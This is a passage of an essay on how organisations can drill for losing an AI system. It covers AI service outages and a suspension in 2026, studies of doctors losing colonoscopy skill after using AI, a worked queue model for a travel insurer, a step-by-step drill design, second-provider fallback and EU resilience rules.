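### Whether people improvise well enough without drills

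Managers who hold few drills can argue that staff are good at improvising, and the official accounts give them some support. PwC found that Irish staff quickly invented workarounds that kept core services going. *When all computers shut down*, a peer-reviewed account of an attack that disabled every computer in one teaching hospital, reports that the numbers of births, heart catheterisations and outpatient visits did not fall. British air traffic controllers kept flights safe in 2023 with a fraction of their usual data capacity.

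These organisations coped partly by doing less. At the teaching hospital, surgery, emergency visits and bed occupancy dropped sharply in the first week and recovered only gradually from the second, as staff restored the records and the imaging archive. NERL kept aircraft safe by holding them on the ground. Doing less is often the right choice, but it shifts the burden to people whom the organisation may not count, such as patients whose operations it cancels. It also depends on other organisations nearby that can take the work. An ambulance in Pensacola could take patients to a hospital that Ascension didn't own, which is harder to arrange when an attack disables a whole country's health service.

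Staff who improvised also drew on earlier experience of working on paper, which managers may not have recognised as practice. Irish community staff who were used to paper charts adapted quickly, and PwC judged that the services best equipped for a long outage were arguably those that still ran on paper. By contrast, *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* summarises a study by Zhao and colleagues of an American trauma centre, where young surgeons who were skilled with digital systems struggled with manual ones after an attack and senior surgeons had to spend extra effort teaching them. If the ability to improvise on paper comes from having once worked on paper, it will shrink as those senior surgeons retire.

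Improvised methods can work during an outage and cause trouble later. The WhatsApp messages and loose sheets that helped Irish staff through May left errors and duplicates that others had to find months afterwards. Staff who had already spent more than a year on the pandemic also reported exhaustion, and goodwill may not last through a second long outage. PwC found impressive effort but poor preparation, and the effort is not a reason to skip the preparation.

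None of this proves that organisations would have done better if they had drilled. The cases show organisations coping, with losses, after little relevant drilling, and there is no matched group that had drilled. A large attack could supply one. If a health service lost its computers at dozens of sites, it could record how recently each had practised on paper, then compare how soon they gave the first correct dose and how many operations they cancelled. Sites that drill are probably better managed in other ways, so the comparison would somewhat overstate the benefit of drills. It would still provide more direct evidence on the reply that organisations can improvise than any of these reviews collected.

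## How to drill the withdrawal of an AI system

An organisation can face an AI withdrawal because the provider's computers fail, a government orders the provider to cut customers off, or its own managers decide to stop using the system. In each case, people have to take over work the AI was doing. The organisation can borrow most of its drill from the hospitals, airlines and online services that already rehearse failures, but it will need to adapt the drill to a few features of AI.

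### Outages and suspensions in 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services had overlapping outages. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives the times in Pacific Time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, confirmed errors at 6.23 a.m. and reported a fix at 9.16. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, marked its incident as resolved at 9.15, and xAI, which makes Grok, reported a fix at 10.05. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

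Nobody has established a common cause for the outages. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue, and SpaceX, which runs Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceX also apologised to "compute partners", and Anthropic had agreed in May to rent the whole of one SpaceX data centre, so a link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible. Some users speculated that people who lost Claude and Grok then overloaded ChatGPT.

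Governments can also cut off an AI system. Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, it received a US order to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check customers' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, about 18 days after losing it.

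This was a mild loss for most customers, because they had used the model for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. A firm that had built its procedures around one model for a year would have had much more to rearrange, with just as little notice.

Fable 5 had also changed when it returned. Anthropic had added a stricter classifier, a smaller AI program that screens requests, and it flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. An older model, Opus 4.8, now answers the requests that the classifier blocks, and the user gets a notice. A plan for ending a withdrawal should therefore include checking that the AI still does the job as before.

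Shorter failures have continued. Claude users had trouble logging in on 13 November, according to Newsbricks' *Claude AI Outage* (2026). On 25 November, ChatGPT gave some users errors for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) from IsAIDownNow, a small outage-tracking site. UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026) reported that the problems also affected paying business customers.

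### How losing an AI differs from losing older automation

An AI system can be wrong while it appears to be working. Older automation could mislead people too, as the flight director did on flight 447, but the mistakes of an AI that reads documents and drafts decisions are harder to see, because a draft that misreads a medical report can be as fluent as a correct one. Staff who check the drafts correct a few errors every day, so they may mistake a sudden rise in errors for a bad morning, and they have no clear signal to switch to working by hand.

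Partial failure causes a similar problem. On 25 November some requests to ChatGPT failed and others went through. A worker in that position will probably keep retrying, because the next attempt might succeed, and so start the manual procedure later than if the AI had failed completely.

Rival providers can also fail together. The coding tool Cursor uses models from several companies, which should protect it if one fails, but on 3 September it had problems that it blamed on trouble at both Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Providers can share suppliers too. During a Microsoft failure on 13 November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had trouble connecting their AI to Microsoft's office software, according to HeadTopics' *Microsoft 365 Outlook Teams Outage Impacts OpenAI Anthropic November 13 2026* (2026), an aggregator's report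 that gets the weekday wrong. One government can also restrict several companies. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in the same weeks as the Fable 5 suspension.

Without the AI system, there may be far more work than people can handle. In 2023, British air traffic staff could enter less than a tenth of the usual flight plans by hand. Organisations that use AI to take on more work with the same staff are creating a similar gap between their workload and what staff can do by hand, and it grows each time they add work or cut a post.

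Finally, people who work with AI may get worse at working without it. Some of the best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy.

### Whether people lose skill when they work with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and doctors who find them in a larger share of patients prevent more cancers. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works.

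*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the centres then had the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before its introduction and three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

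Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If adenomas were equally common in both groups, the doctors missed about one in five of the patients whose adenomas they would have found before.

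The later patients had a median age of 59, against 62 before, and people aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of having an adenoma found. More of the later patients were men, which should have raised the detection rate. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they could not randomise the before-and-after comparison, so other changes that winter may explain part of the fall.

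*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes this criticism and adds that the study covered short periods in a single country. The review found direct evidence of lost skill after AI use only in this study. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of reactions from Science Media Centre Spain. Budzyń and two co-authors later described their work as hypothesis-generating.

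The Norwegian trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. This is quicker than counting patients with adenomas, because no laboratory has to examine the tissue.

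| Share of patients with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results barely changed. The others did better while they had the AI. After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found neither a lasting gain nor a loss.

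The trial weakens the claim that AI erodes skill but does not rule it out. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also got no measurable help from the AI, so they had little reason to start relying on it. Several of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

The studies also differed in when doctors worked without AI. In Poland, the doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. In Norway, the experienced doctors' examinations after the AI was removed took place on average about four months later than those with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result is a better guide to the first day of an outage, and the Norwegian result to a suspension that lasts for months.

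In both studies, doctors still did the whole examination themselves while a program pointed things out. Someone who only approves an AI's drafts practises far less of the task and could lose more skill than either group did, though neither study shows how much more.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a travel insurer's customers ask it to approve treatment when they fall ill abroad. Requests arrive at 100 an hour, day and night. An AI reads the policy and the medical report and drafts a decision, which an employee checks. The team can handle 120 requests an hour with the AI and 40 without it.

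If the AI fails for six hours, 600 requests arrive and the team handles 240, so 360 are waiting when the AI comes back. New requests keep arriving at 100 an hour, which leaves capacity for only 20 old ones an hour, so clearing the queue takes 18 hours. A one-hour drill would leave 60 requests, which would take three hours to clear. A manager who saw only that drill would reasonably conclude that the fallback was fine.

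In general, if a requests arrive each hour, the team handles c with the AI and h by hand, and the loss lasts T hours, then

backlog = (a − h) × T

time to clear it = (a − h) × T / (c − a)

Clearing the queue takes this insurer three times as long as the AI was unavailable, and would take six times as long if the team could handle only 110 requests an hour with the AI. An organisation that cuts staff until it can only just keep up with requests when the AI is working will therefore recover slowly, even if its people work by hand as well as they ever did.

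The queue also affects how long customers wait. The figures below assume that the team answers requests in the order they arrive and that the insurer has promised an answer within two hours.

| Length of the loss | Requests waiting when the AI returns | Time to clear them | Longest wait | Requests answered late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 3 hours | 36 minutes | 0 |
| 3 hours | 180 | 9 hours | 1 hour 48 minutes | 0 |
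| 4 hours 24 minutes, as on 25 November | 264 | 13 hours | 2 hours 38 minutes | About 430 |
| 6 hours | 360 | 18 hours | 3 hours 36 minutes | About 1,070 |

The insurer first misses its two-hour limit 3 hours and 20 minutes after losing the system. The late request arrives at 80 minutes, and the team gets to it just as the limit runs out. A drill that ended earlier would show no late requests.

In the six-hour case, about 470 customers who write while the AI is unavailable get late answers. So do about 600 who write in the six hours after it returns, because their requests join the end of the queue. Observers who leave when the AI returns would therefore miss most of the harm.

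Tiredness has a fairly small effect on the queue. If the team's output dropped from 40 to 30 an hour for the second half of the loss, the backlog would be 390 instead of 360. Tiredness might have a much larger effect on mistakes, which this calculation leaves out.

An AI system that keeps running but makes mistakes creates no queue at first. Suppose it starts to misread one report in 20 and nobody notices for six hours. By then the team has approved 600 decisions, about 30 of them wrong, and does not know which. Rechecking them all by hand would take the whole team 15 hours, and new requests would have to wait.

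For a suspension as long as Fable 5's, the same calculation gives about 26,000 waiting requests and 54 days to clear them. An insurer could not operate that way, so it would have to find another AI, hire people, pass customers to a competitor or stop selling policies. A drill of the manual procedure alone would not help it choose between them.

### Designing the drill

1. Choose one task and define the least service that the organisation must keep up. Suppose that 30 of the insurer's 100 requests an hour are urgent, because a hospital is waiting for approval before it treats someone. The insurer could promise to answer those within two hours and let the rest wait. Since the team can handle 40 by hand, this is possible on paper. If managers already know that it isn't, they should record a failure and fix it first, as Google does.
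2. Choose the type of loss. The AI can be absent, slow, wrong without warning, or cut off for weeks, and each needs a different drill.
3. Announce a window instead of a date, such as March to May, as some organisations already do.
4. Draw the shifts at random, nights and weekends included. The person who makes the draw should not manage the shifts.
5. Run the drill until the buffers have gone. Buffers are whatever hides the loss for a while, such as a short queue, drafts that the AI had already finished, or an experienced colleague who puts off her lunch. The insurer needs at least 3 hours and 20 minutes to see its first late answer, and more if it wants to see a change of shift.
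6. Protect the public with a standby team that still has the AI, and agree on a stopping rule before the start. For example, the standby team takes over any urgent request that has waited 90 minutes, and the organiser ends the drill if this happens ten times.
7. Measure how long people took to notice the loss, how long they took to switch to working by hand, how much work they did each hour, and how many mistakes they made. Keep counting until the queue is back to normal.
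8. Compare the results with ordinary shifts on the same weekday and at the same hour, because people make mistakes with AI too.
9. Repeat with other staff. Four passes in a row would still not rule out a fallback that fails about half the time, by the formula for runs of passed drills.

The four types of loss call for different preparations:

| Type of loss | How to stage it | What the organiser learns |
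|---|---|---|
| Absent | Block the team's access to the AI | Whether people can find the manual procedure and keep to it |
| Slow or unreliable | Make one request in three fail | How long people keep trying before they give up on the AI |
| Wrong without warning | Put known mistakes into the drafts, and have a hidden checker correct them before anything reaches a customer | Whether anyone notices, and whether that person can stop the others relying on the AI |
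| Cut off for weeks | Keep one team off the AI for several shifts, then plan the rest on paper | Which work the organisation would stop doing, and who would staff the nights |

The third drill is the hardest to run well. Employees may correct a planted mistake and carry on without noticing that the AI has gone wrong, so the organiser should time how long it takes before someone tells the team to stop trusting the drafts. As a simple precaution, the team could count its corrections every hour. If it normally corrects one draft in an hour and has just corrected five, someone should ask why. The planted mistakes should differ from drill to drill, because practice with varied failures seems to carry over better than practice with a single one.

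The standby team lets the insurer run a long drill without creating a queue of 360 sick people. The insurer can withdraw the AI from one-tenth of its staff and send them one-tenth of the requests. That team gets 10 requests an hour and handles 4, so in proportion to its workload it falls behind as fast as the whole company would in a real loss. After six hours it has 36 requests waiting. The rest of the staff, who still have the AI, receive 90 requests an hour and can handle 108. Their spare capacity of 18 an hour is three times the 6 an hour that the drill team leaves behind, so they could take over all of those requests.

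Like Netflix's small experiments, this drill puts little load on resources the whole company shares, such as a medical adviser on the telephone. The insurer could gradually enlarge the drill, as Meta did with its power tests, and stop well before it includes everyone.

Switching off an AI for practice can harm patients. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, every 100 examinations without the AI would leave about eight more patients with an undetected adenoma. Many studies of ordinary practice found no such benefit, so the harm could be close to zero. A clinic that expects its AI to help has to take the higher figure seriously, and could hold some of the practice on recorded examinations.

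Even so, doctors have begun to ask for regular practice without AI. In a letter under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider this harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or misleading. They propose "AI-off practice", in routine work or simulation, and separate records of how well people perform with and without the AI.

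The Polish centres have shown that scheduled withdrawal is workable, although they did it for research. The AI was switched on and off automatically by date, so staff didn't have to remember to do it and couldn't skip it on a busy day. An organisation could do the same on a few randomly chosen days each quarter, which would give staff practice and allow a comparison with ordinary working. How often people need such days is unknown, because neither colonoscopy study varied the amount of unaided practice.

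### Keeping a second AI provider instead

Many managers would rather pay for a second AI than run these drills. At the travel insurer, a second AI of similar quality would handle 100 requests an hour, while staff can handle 40, and it would not get tired or need a roster. After the September outages, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advised companies to use models from several providers but still keep fallback workflows and continuity plans.

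A second provider covers the most common case, an outage of a few hours at one company. It also covers the suspension of a single model, though another model from the same company would be enough for that. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June, for example, could have gone back to Opus 4.8 the same evening.

On 3 September, whether a second provider helped would have depended on which one a company had chosen. Moving from Claude to Grok would have achieved nothing. Gemini had a narrower problem, and Google never confirmed a full outage, so a company with Gemini in reserve would probably have kept working.

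Shared failures can greatly increase the time that two providers are down together. Suppose, with invented figures, that each is down for 0.5% of the year, or 44 hours. If their failures were independent, they would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime came from a shared cause, they would be down together for more than four hours. The insurer can find out how much of its providers' downtime is shared only by asking them where their models run, and Dai complained that providers disclose too little for customers to judge this.

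Several kinds of withdrawal would defeat both providers at once:

- The insurer's own network or login system fails, so its staff cannot reach any AI.
- A government restricts advanced models from more than one company.
- A regulator or the insurer's own board decides that an AI should not be drafting these decisions at all.
- The fault is in what the AI reads, such as an outdated copy of the policy, and both models draft the same wrong answer from it.

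A second model can help detect the remaining kind of silent error, where one model has deteriorated and the other has not. The insurer could count how often the two models disagree when drafting the same sample of decisions. A sudden rise would be a sign of errors that a human checker might miss.

The second provider is also a fallback and needs testing. Instructions written and adjusted for one model may work less well with another. The account may have a usage limit that nobody has raised, or the only person with the password may be on holiday. The easiest test is to send the second provider a small share of real work every day, and all of it for a few hours now and then. This would also show whether it can handle the full load, though not whether it could do so on a day when the first provider's other customers were switching to it too.

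Giving up manual fallback makes sense when a long delay harms nobody, or when people could never do a useful fraction of the work. A company that uses AI to sort millions of photographs gains little from a team that can sort a few thousand. The British panel similarly agreed that NERL should not hire enough staff to replace its flight-plan computer.

The choice is different when a small part of the work is urgent. The insurer's staff can handle 40 requests an hour by hand, which is enough for the 30 urgent ones, where failure would be worst. It should probably use the second AI for volume and keep manual fallback for the urgent requests. The drill would then be smaller, because staff would need to practise only the urgent decisions. But they would have to keep making some of those decisions unaided, or they would gradually lose the ability to handle 40 an hour.

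### What the rules require

Financial firms in the European Union already have to run tests close to a drill of AI withdrawal. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. As adopted in 2022, it requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their continuity plans for computer systems at least once a year, and all but the smallest must include a switch to backup capacity. A firm that relies on an outside computing service for a critical or important function must also have a plan for leaving the provider, test it sufficiently and review it periodically.

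An AI model that a firm rents by subscription would probably count as an outside computing service. If approving treatment counts as a critical function, the travel insurer would then have to show that it could leave its AI provider without disrupting its business or harming its customers. This requirement goes further than the yearly backup test for American grid operators, because it covers leaving a provider for good as well as a sudden failure.

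The rules on yearly tests and exit plans do not specifically require a firm to show that people can do the work by hand, so the insurer could apparently satisfy them by moving to its second AI provider on an announced date. The rules also do not require an unannounced shift or a test in which the AI keeps running but gives wrong answers. A supervisor who wanted to know about these would have to ask for the results of the insurer's own drill.
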